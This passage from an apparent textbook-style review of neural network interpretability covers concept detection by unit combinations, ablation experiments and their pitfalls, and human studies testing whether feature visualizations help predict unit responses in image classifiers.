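In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with combinations of units for detecting concepts. They mostly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and took the concept labels from Broden. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they found the channel with the highest IoU on the training images. They also trained a weight for every channel in the layer, so that the weighted sum of the channels' thresholded activations would mark the concept's pixels. In a second task, they predicted whether an image contained a concept, using each channel's average activation over the image. They tested the single channels and the combinations on separate images.

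The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single channel.

| Convolutional layer | Marking the pixels | Classifying the image |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A combination can always copy the best single channel by giving every other channel a weight of zero, so one would expect it to do better most of the time. When it did worse, the cause was usually too few training images or very small objects. In the fifth layer, the combination was worse than the best single channel at classifying 133 concepts, and 103 of these had 20 or fewer positive training images.

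The number of channels a concept needs is more informative. Fong and Vedaldi found that concepts needed far more than one channel, but well short of the whole layer. When they kept only the channels with the largest weights, out of 256 in the fifth layer, and retrained, classification stopped improving at about 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. For marking a concept's pixels, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

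Thresholding probably inflates the figure for colors. After thresholding, each channel is active on 0.5% of positions. Every pixel has one of eleven color labels, so an average color covers about 9% of pixels. Covering that area would take at least 18 channels, even if a single channel's activations tracked the color perfectly before thresholding. The classification results don't have this problem because they use activations without a threshold.

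In the last three layers, for around 80% of concepts, the channels with higher weights in the combination also tended to be better detectors on their own. A typical concept therefore seems to have a few fairly good units and many weaker ones that add something. However, the trained weights show only that a layer contains information about a concept, not that the rest of the network uses it in the same way.

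Combinations can also be chosen without the labels that Fong and Vedaldi used. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) sorted images into 256 groups by their activations in an early layer of a ResNet50, and used the centre of each group as a direction. They scored directions and single units by how similar their top five images were according to another network, and the directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units. However, the method should almost guarantee that a direction's top images look alike, because each direction points towards a group of images with similar activations.

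Their second test is more convincing. A program compared two new images with a direction's top images and had to pick which of the two activated the direction more strongly. It did better for the grouped directions than for units, even with images that activated them less strongly. The advantage was largest when the program compared only the images' colors, and smaller when it compared their classes.

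### Units that cover several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often the same channel was the best for several concepts. In the first layer, around 15% of channels were each the best at marking at least 20 concepts. Some sharing is unavoidable, because with about 64 channels and 682 concepts, the average channel must be the best for more than ten. Shared channels can also respond to related concepts. One channel in the fifth layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to detect the torso of a grazing animal.

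A single-concept label can't distinguish these cases, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to labels that combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They used a beam search because there are too many combinations to try them all. At each step, the search extends each of the ten best formulas so far with each concept in turn, then keeps the ten best results.

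The unit with 400 active pixels has an IoU of 0.25 for "lamp" because it is active on 200 of the 600 lamp pixels. If "candle" covers another 300 pixels, none of them labelled "lamp", and the unit is active on 150 of them, then "lamp OR candle" covers 900 pixels and overlaps the unit's active pixels on 350. The union is 400 + 900 − 350 = 950 pixels, so the IoU rises to about 0.37.

Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten. Some of this gain is automatic, because a search over longer formulas still includes the short ones. Even the higher figure leaves most of the units' behaviour unexplained. But the longer formulas corrected some misleading labels. Unit 106 apparently detects sports fields in general, though its best single-concept label was "bullring",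 with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

They then inspected a random sample of 128 units and their formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated things. Among the 88 meaningful units, ten detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue. The proportions depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as related.

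Concepts may share units partly because a layer has too few units. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768, detectors emerged for many more concepts, although accuracy stayed about the same. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few more, but this might be because the labels included few other concepts to match.

A unit with a clear label isn't necessarily useful. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One unit responded when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second did not, which is a crude sign of a contradiction. In this network, the better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the network was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene network, the correlation was 0.31.

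### What labelled concepts can miss

All these scores depend on which concepts have labels. Mu and Andreas examined a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a list of unrelated objects. Its images showed that it detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Network Dissection likewise labelled a unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". A unit can thus seem polysemantic, or seem to detect nothing, because nobody labelled what it detects. Missing labels probably don't explain the result of the rotation test, though, since there is no obvious reason why a random rotation would favour unlabelled concepts.

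The threshold also discards most of a unit's activations, since it counts only the top 0.5% of pixels as active. As a result, even a perfect detector for an average color could score an IoU of at most about 0.055, barely above the cut-off for a detector. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single channel for "dog" marked no dog pixels in many images of dogs, often because no activation in the image reached the threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) responded by dividing each unit's activations into several ranges and searching for a formula for each range.

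The beam search may also miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search guaranteed to find the best formula among those it allows. They found that where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the beam search's formulas were not the best available. Even finding the best formula requires images in which a person or program has outlined every concept. *CoSy* (2024) notes that this requirement limits Network Dissection and its extension mainly to convolutional units.

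## Switching units off

Top examples, computed inputs and concept scores show what activates a unit, but not whether the rest of the network uses its response. Ablation tests this directly. The researcher holds the unit's activation at the same value for every input and measures how much worse the network performs. In 2018, two groups ablated units in image classifiers and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether single units are worth studying.

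### Choosing a constant and an outcome

Zero ablation fixes a unit's activation at zero, and mean ablation fixes it at its average over a dataset. Suppose a unit outputs 8 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest. Zero ablation changes its output on only a tenth of the images. Mean ablation sets it to 0.8 on every image, a value it never otherwise takes. This may be why mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation to the convolutional networks tested in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018).

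For units without a rectifier, zero may be an unusual value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a language model's components. Mean ablation usually stays closer to normal activations, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that it removes only the information that varies across the dataset. If every text in the dataset is in English, a component that signals "English" will still do so after mean ablation.

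The researcher also has to choose what to measure. For a classifier, the obvious choice is overall accuracy, but the researcher can also measure accuracy on each class. If every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops for each class.

### Selective units that seem not to matter

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units with the clearest preferences are also the most important. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They measured a unit's selectivity as

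(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero, treating a whole channel as one unit in the convolutional networks, and recorded how much the network's error on test images rose. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the rise in error, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to raise the error less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed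 no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units raised the error no more than removing others.

In a second set of experiments, Morcos and colleagues compared whole networks by removing more and more units in random order and plotting the remaining accuracy, a method they called cumulative ablation. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which could therefore only memorise, lost their training accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, all trained on ordinary data, the five that generalised best withstood the removals better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 more networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

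Morcos and colleagues suggest that this is because memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a unit removed at random is more likely to be needed. This explanation concerns how many units a network depends on, not which ones, so a network could generalise well and still depend most on its selective units. They link the two findings through batch normalization, which made networks less selective and more resistant to ablation.

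They concluded that highly selective units might be harmful, and that looking for a unit's optimal input, as in activation maximization, "may be misleading". They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A unit that outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle detects animals perfectly, but it scores only 0.29 because μ_max = 1 and μ_rest = 5/9. This can't be the whole explanation for their result, because they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts information about several classes, and it predicted damage no better.

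### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy class by class. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 types of scene. Removing a unit whose top images showed beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for the "waterfall" class, and accuracy also fell for other classes, including fountains and hot springs. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while no unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

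Suppose a classifier has 100 classes, 100 test images per class and an accuracy of 80% for each class. One unit is vital to a single class, and another helps slightly with all of them.

| Unit removed | Accuracy on the worst-hit class | Accuracy on each other class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Vital to one class | 20% | 80% | 79.4% |
| Slightly useful to all | 79% | 79% | 79% |

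Removing the first unit leaves the network almost unable to recognise one class but adds only 60 errors on the 10,000 test images. Removing the second adds 100 errors, so that unit looks more important by overall accuracy, although the loss in any single class is too small to notice. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their scene network. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal tended to reduce overall accuracy and the more it tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-hit class.

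The largest of 365 drops in accuracy will be fairly large even if the changes are random, so this measure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues provided one by rotating the layer at random and removing single directions from the result. This usually lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class by less than removing a unit did. They also removed the units that mattered most to each class, one after another. Removing five lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made hardly any difference.

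Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed, using only how well the unit's activations matched labelled concepts. On units from two networks left out of its training, the program picked the right class out of 365 in 38.7% of cases. What a unit responds to is therefore a fairly good guide to what the network uses it for, at least in this layer.

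*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an audio model. Switching off 22 neurons that responded specifically to angry and happy speech reduced accuracy on those two emotions, while accuracy on the others changed little. Switching off random neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

### Removing and adding objects

Bau and colleagues removed units from the scene classifier in which they had found the airplane unit. For a given class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images. They then removed small groups of these units and tested how well the network could tell the class from all the others on new images. Both sides were weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

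For "ski resort", the top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it went from recognising about 63% of ski resorts to about 7%. Its accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues instead kept the top 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, though the network could do little else. Removing the top 20 units for other classes had a similar effect, reducing accuracy on each class to 53.0% on average.

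So a class depends on a small set of units. The units with the clearest concept labels were important to many classes, which makes sense if they detect things like snow or trees that appear in many kinds of scene.

Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage switching them off caused, then looked at what the units responded to. They reversed the order in an image generator that drew churches. Its units were active before the picture existed, so they compared the units' activity with the finished pictures. They found the 20 units whose activity best matched the position of trees, then set them to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been.

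They also switched units on. Forcing 20 "door" units to a high activation at one spot on a building usually added a door whose size and style suited the building. The same change almost never produced a door in a tree or in the sky. The units therefore cause doors to appear, but their effect depends on the rest of the network. They may also not be the only cause. In a generator of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit that matched windows well, yet the network sometimes produced large windows while that unit was inactive.

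### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows whether a finished network relies on a unit, but not whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing selectivity during training. Training normally minimises a measure of classification error. They minimised

error − α · (average selectivity),

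using the same selectivity index as before, averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α makes training push selectivity down, and a positive α pushes it up. They trained 20 networks for each value of α.

An 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57% without the extra term. These are the main results for it:

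| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at 0 |
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Even the smallest tested increase in selectivity reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall from 0.22 to 0.07 before accuracy dropped measurably, but lowering it did not raise accuracy.

A strong extra term can harm training whatever it rewards, so the collapse at α = 5 is not very informative by itself. Comparing α = 2 with α = −2 gives better evidence because the two terms are equally strong. The less selective networks were about six points more accurate.

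Leavitt and Morcos tested whether selectivity had just moved from single units to other directions, where the index would not register it. They searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective, so the selectivity had not merely moved, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the amount that could be recovered stayed about the same for all values of α. Those are among the layers where researchers usually find object detectors.

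Networks may develop selective units, even though they can later do without them, because the units help early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then falls. Removing selective units from these layers did much more damage during that period than later.

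### What the disagreement comes to

The two 2018 studies mostly address different questions, and their measurements agree. A unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it will harm the network's overall performance, but a fairly good guide to which classes the network will then recognise less well. Explaining how a network recognises ski resorts requires the second kind of information, and Morcos and colleagues' results give little reason to distrust it. Those results do give a reason not to assume that a unit is important just because its top images are easy to describe.

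But averaging over classes doesn't explain everything. With only ten classes, a 50-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by five points, which would be easy to see. Many selective units in the digit network had almost no effect, so they can't have been vital even to their own class. Other units may have carried the same information. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that supports this. Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' single-unit result, but found that selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively.

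Leavitt and Morcos found that a network can learn to classify images even when few of its units are selective. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding, because an ordinary network that has learned a bed unit may still depend on it to recognise bedrooms.

### Backup by other components

If two units both detect waterfalls and the next layer uses whichever is more active, removing both may leave the network unable to recognize waterfalls. Removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

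Later components can also partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers, not single neurons, from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that each required a fact to complete, and measured the change in the score of the model's preferred next word. When they removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so dropout can't be the cause. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small effect from removing a component does not show that the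 component is unimportant.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this apparent repair comes from components following the same rules as before the ablation. Suppose component A adds 10 to a score and component B always subtracts 0.3 times whatever A adds, so the total is 7. Without A, B subtracts nothing, and the total falls by 7 even though A was contributing 10. B seems to have compensated for the other 3, but it is still subtracting 0.3 times whatever A adds, which is now zero.

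To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference in score between the two answers. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps rather than removing them, moving between their values for a true statement and its false counterpart, in either direction. At each step, they measured the contribution of later components. If a component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should bend suddenly. Instead, the contributions changed nearly linearly, and straight lines predicted the intermediate steps quite well. Of 81 later components, 68 changed reliably with the main neurons, and 52 of those worked against them. The evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, so it is too early to say that all apparent repair works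 this way.

### Activations the network never meets

Ablation understates a unit's importance when other units take over its role. It can also overstate the unit's importance, because the constant that replaces the unit's activation may be a value that the later layers never received in training.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Zero is twice as far from the midpoint as 2 is, so setting the neuron to zero sends a "false" signal twice as strong as normal instead of removing the signal. Ahmad and colleagues show that zero ablation and mean ablation both impose a signal in this way, and that its strength varies between pairs of statements without the researcher choosing it.

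Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of a component's information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = arg min E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E is the average over inputs. Every constant removes the same information, since none of them depends on x. If zero does more damage than a*, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

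They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which the model has to choose the correct name from two. For a typical component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from inserting the zero. These components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so the figures may not hold for single neurons.

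This problem is less likely to affect the image experiments when they remove one unit, because a unit followed by a rectifier is often at zero anyway. It is harder to rule out when they remove many units at once. No ordinary photograph switches off exactly the 492 units that Bau and colleagues removed, so the network's near-total failure on other scenes may be due to the unfamiliar combination of activations as well as the missing information.

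## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

Ablation shows what a network loses without a unit, but not whether a researcher can understand the unit from its strongest inputs. If those inputs are a good guide, people who have seen them should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. Experiments since 2020 suggest that people can do this to some extent, but mainly when the new images also produce extreme responses.

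### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they describe as the first such test on hidden units. They used GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), an image classifier that researchers had often visualized. They treated each channel as one unit, averaging its activations over all positions.

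In each trial of the main experiment, a participant saw nine reference images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and the participant had to pick the one with the high activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The references were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images computed with Olah and colleagues' method. A third condition had no references.

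Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the experiment, which covered 45 units from all nine of the network's main blocks of layers, from mixed3a to mixed5b. Borowski and colleagues picked 36 of these units at random and nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic images (the margin is two standard errors) and 92 ± 2% with photographs, which were only meant to be a simple baseline. Without references, they were close to chance. They also answered more confidently and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

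A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of references. Participants answered correctly 73 ± 4% of the time with a single strongly activating photograph and 64 ± 5% with a single synthetic image (the paper's abstract gives 65%). With nine high and nine low references, as in the first experiment, they were correct 91 ± 3% of the time for photographs and 72 ± 4% for synthetic images. The result for synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, so their benefit is less certain than either margin of error suggests. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

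Photographs resemble other photographs more than synthetic images do, so the comparison may seem unfair to synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units respond to natural images. But the resemblance can also let people choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that most activate it show birds, and someone who wrongly concludes that it detects beaks will still pick the photograph of a bird.

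### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this shortcut is much less useful. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed the square to keep the activation as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked to pick the copy with the higher activation. Both copies come from the same photograph, so the answer depends on which part of the picture matters to the unit. This task should favour synthetic images, because they supposedly isolate the cause of an activation.

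The experiment used 18 units from GoogLeNet, with 50 paid online workers for each type of reference. The table also includes two simple rules that use no information about the unit.

| Basis for the choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Rule: pick the copy that hides less of the main object | 63 ± 1% |
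| Rule: pick the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

The abstract gives an accuracy of 68% for synthetic images. All the references helped a little, and synthetic images did not help significantly more than the others. In the partly blurred photographs, only the patch that mattered most to the unit stayed sharp, but this hint did not raise accuracy further.

Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. But some trials had no clear answer because the two copies had similar activations, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference between them. Such trials would lower the scores in every condition, so they don't explain why synthetic images did no better than photographs.

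### Larger and newer networks

Networks larger than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, might have units that are easier to understand because they can divide their features among more units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by giving the original two-choice task to online workers for nine image classifiers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The study covered 767 units, with about 30 people judging each one.

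With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network where the researchers compared the two. They left out transformers, for which they found no generally accepted way to compute synthetic images. Synthetic images worked considerably better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one. This fits the idea that the search in ordinary networks finds patterns that affect the unit strongly but mean little to people.

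### Why extreme images make the task easier

The 80% accuracy may overstate how well participants could predict the unit's response, because they were choosing between photographs from opposite ends of its activation range. Someone with only a vague idea of what the unit detects can often tell such photographs apart. The same idea may not help with two ordinary photographs, which produce much closer activations.

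A simple model gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Suppose a unit's activations on photographs follow a bell curve, and a person guesses each activation with a random error whose typical size doesn't depend on the activation. The two photographs in the most extreme pair lie about 3.6 standard deviations above and below the average, roughly where the 200th highest and 200th lowest of 1.3 million photographs would be. If the person gets 80% of pairs this extreme right, the model gives the following results for other pairs.

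| The two photographs | Standard deviations from the average | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near the extremes | 3.6 | 80% |
| 99th and 1st percentile | 2.3 | 71% |
| 95th and 5th percentile | 1.6 | 65% |
| 85th and 15th percentile | 1.0 | 60% |
| Chosen at random | Varies | 55% |

This person's guesses correlate with the actual activations at only about 0.16. Someone can therefore score 80% on extreme pairs while knowing very little about how the unit normally behaves.

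Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated their experiment on two of the networks, using less extreme pairs but the same references. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The units that people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder versions.

The harder task would be unfair if moderate activations had a different cause from the highest ones. The researchers argue against this because the distribution of activations they examined had a single smooth peak, with no separate group of high values. However, a single peak doesn't rule out several causes. In the earlier example of a unit that responds to dog faces and, less strongly, to flowers, the two ranges of activation overlap and may form one smooth curve. References showing only dogs would then not help anyone predict the response to a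 flower, which would be a limitation of the references as much as a flaw in the test.

The reference images with the lowest activations also make the task easier. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a 2026 study of how well people understand vision models, gives an example in which these low references show that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can then rule out one of the two new images without knowing what the unit does detect. The study describes a control that replaces the high references with images that reveal almost nothing about the feature, so people who rely only on understanding the feature should score 50%. Borowski and colleagues had earlier found that adding low references tended to raise accuracy, and three of their participants said that these images were important to their decisions. Because they measured activations before the rectifier removes negative values,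 knowing what produces a very low activation in their experiment may also reveal little about what the network uses.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a more demanding task. Participants study five top-activating images for a learned feature, then rate its activation as low, medium or high in 16 parts of each of ten new images, half of them top-activating and half random. The task took 25 minutes on average for two features, one for bare branches and one for water, which helps explain why most studies use the simpler choice.

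### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore gave the two-choice task to a program, using photographs as references.

1. Measure how similar each new image is to every reference, using a separate network trained to match human judgements of similarity.
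2. For each new image, subtract its average similarity to the low references from its average similarity to the high ones.
3. Favour the image with the larger difference, and convert the gap between the two differences into a probability of being right.
4. Average this probability over 20 pairs of new images to get the unit's score.

For example, if one image has average similarities of 0.6 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, its difference is 0.3. If the other has 0.4 and 0.5, its difference is −0.1, so the program favours the first.

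The program's scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for the same units. This is close to the estimated ceiling of 0.82, which is below 1 because a score based on 30 answers depends partly on chance. The researchers then used the program to pick the untested units in two networks that it predicted would be easiest and hardest. A new group of 236 people found the predicted easy units easier than random units and the predicted hard units harder.

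The program only compares how images look, without any information about what a unit detects, and this accounts for most of the variation in human scores. The two-choice task may therefore mostly measure whether a unit's strongest images look like each other and unlike its weakest ones. Scores were above chance even for a network with random weights, apparently because many of its units respond to color.

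The researchers applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. During one network's training, the average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple features such as colors, then replace them with features that are harder for people to recognize.

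*VITAL* (2025) introduced a method for computing synthetic images and compared it with others in a study with 58 people. Participants judged how well the images fitted a given word or a unit's top photographs, and also described images in their own words. VITAL's images did best, including in a separate multiple-choice test. But matching a synthetic image to a unit's top photographs doesn't show that someone could predict the unit's response to ordinary ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) developed ways for online workers to check written descriptions of neurons on more than the neurons' strongest inputs. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the AI judge, GPT-5.4, is given only a neuron's top images and maps of where the neuron is active, so its verdicts don't cover ordinary activations.

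### What a maximum implies about other values

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) add a mathematical reason for caution in *Don't trust your eyes*. They consider how much anyone could infer from the inputs that activate a unit most and least, even with perfect reasoning. They treat the unit as a function f that maps every image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations, and must predict f(x) for a new image x.

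Guessing halfway between a unit's highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the unit's response function f, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any prediction method, another unit has the same strongest and weakest inputs, and the method can be wrong about that unit by at least half the range. The method also can't reliably predict whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

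For example, suppose two units respond to the brightness x of a single pixel. Each unit's activation increases throughout, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. But the first reaches 0.95 by x = 0.4, while the second is still at 0.05 at x = 0.6. At x = 0.5, the first is therefore above 0.95 and the second is below 0.05. Someone who knew only each unit's maximum and minimum couldn't tell which was which, even if they also knew that activation always rises with brightness.

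Geirhos and colleagues worked out what other assumptions would allow:

| What the researcher knows about f | Is reliable prediction possible? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No |
| It always rises as the inputs rise, or it is convex, or it consists of linear pieces | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | Only whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and only if the rate is low |
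| It is linear, apart from a constant, with two or more input numbers | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, with one input number | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

Whether a linear unit's preferred input determines its other responses depends on the limits on the input. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), the input's length was fixed, so the best input pointed in the direction of the weights and determined the unit's other responses. In the result for linear functions, each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, so the best input for every unit with positive weights is (1, 1). For example, units with weights (3, 4) and (6, 1) both range from 0 at (0, 0) to 7 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first gives 3, which is closer to its minimum, and the second gives 6, which is closer to its maximum.

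These theorems concern what can be guaranteed, so they don't show that predictions usually fail in trained networks, and people in the experiments did better than chance. The theorems also assume that the researcher knows only the two extremes, but in practice researchers can record a unit's activations on thousands of ordinary photographs. Those measurements would rule out many of the functions that share the same maximum, which a clearer picture of the maximum can't do.

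Geirhos and colleagues also showed that they could change a network's visualizations while its ImageNet accuracy barely moved, from 69.146% to 68.744%.

### Checking how the network processes synthetic images

That demonstration involved deliberate tampering, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary GoogLeNet processes synthetic and natural images differently. They computed a synthetic image for each output unit, such as "cat", and compared its activations in every earlier layer with those from photographs of cats. If the synthetic image shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as the photographs.

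They measured the similarity of two images by the rank correlation between the activations each image produces in a layer. They then rescaled it so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.2 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.23 between a synthetic cat image and a cat photograph, the rescaled similarity of the synthetic image is (0.23 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1.

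The similarity was close to zero for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. By this measure, a synthetic cat was no more like a photograph of a cat in the earlier layers than a photograph of a pizza would be. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

Some of the difference is expected, because a synthetic image has unusual colors and textures and lacks the backgrounds that photographs of a class often share. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that the middle layers, where others had reported detectors for parts of objects, should still respond similarly. The evidence comes from the output units of one network and one way of computing images, so hidden units or stronger image priors might give different results.

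### Forming hypotheses and confirming them

Defenders of these visualizations can reply that the images are meant to suggest hypotheses, which other tests must confirm. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using them for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside dataset examples. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

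Nguyen and colleagues used this approach with the captioning network that generated a caption about a bird on a branch. They edited a real photograph to check what the computed images had suggested.

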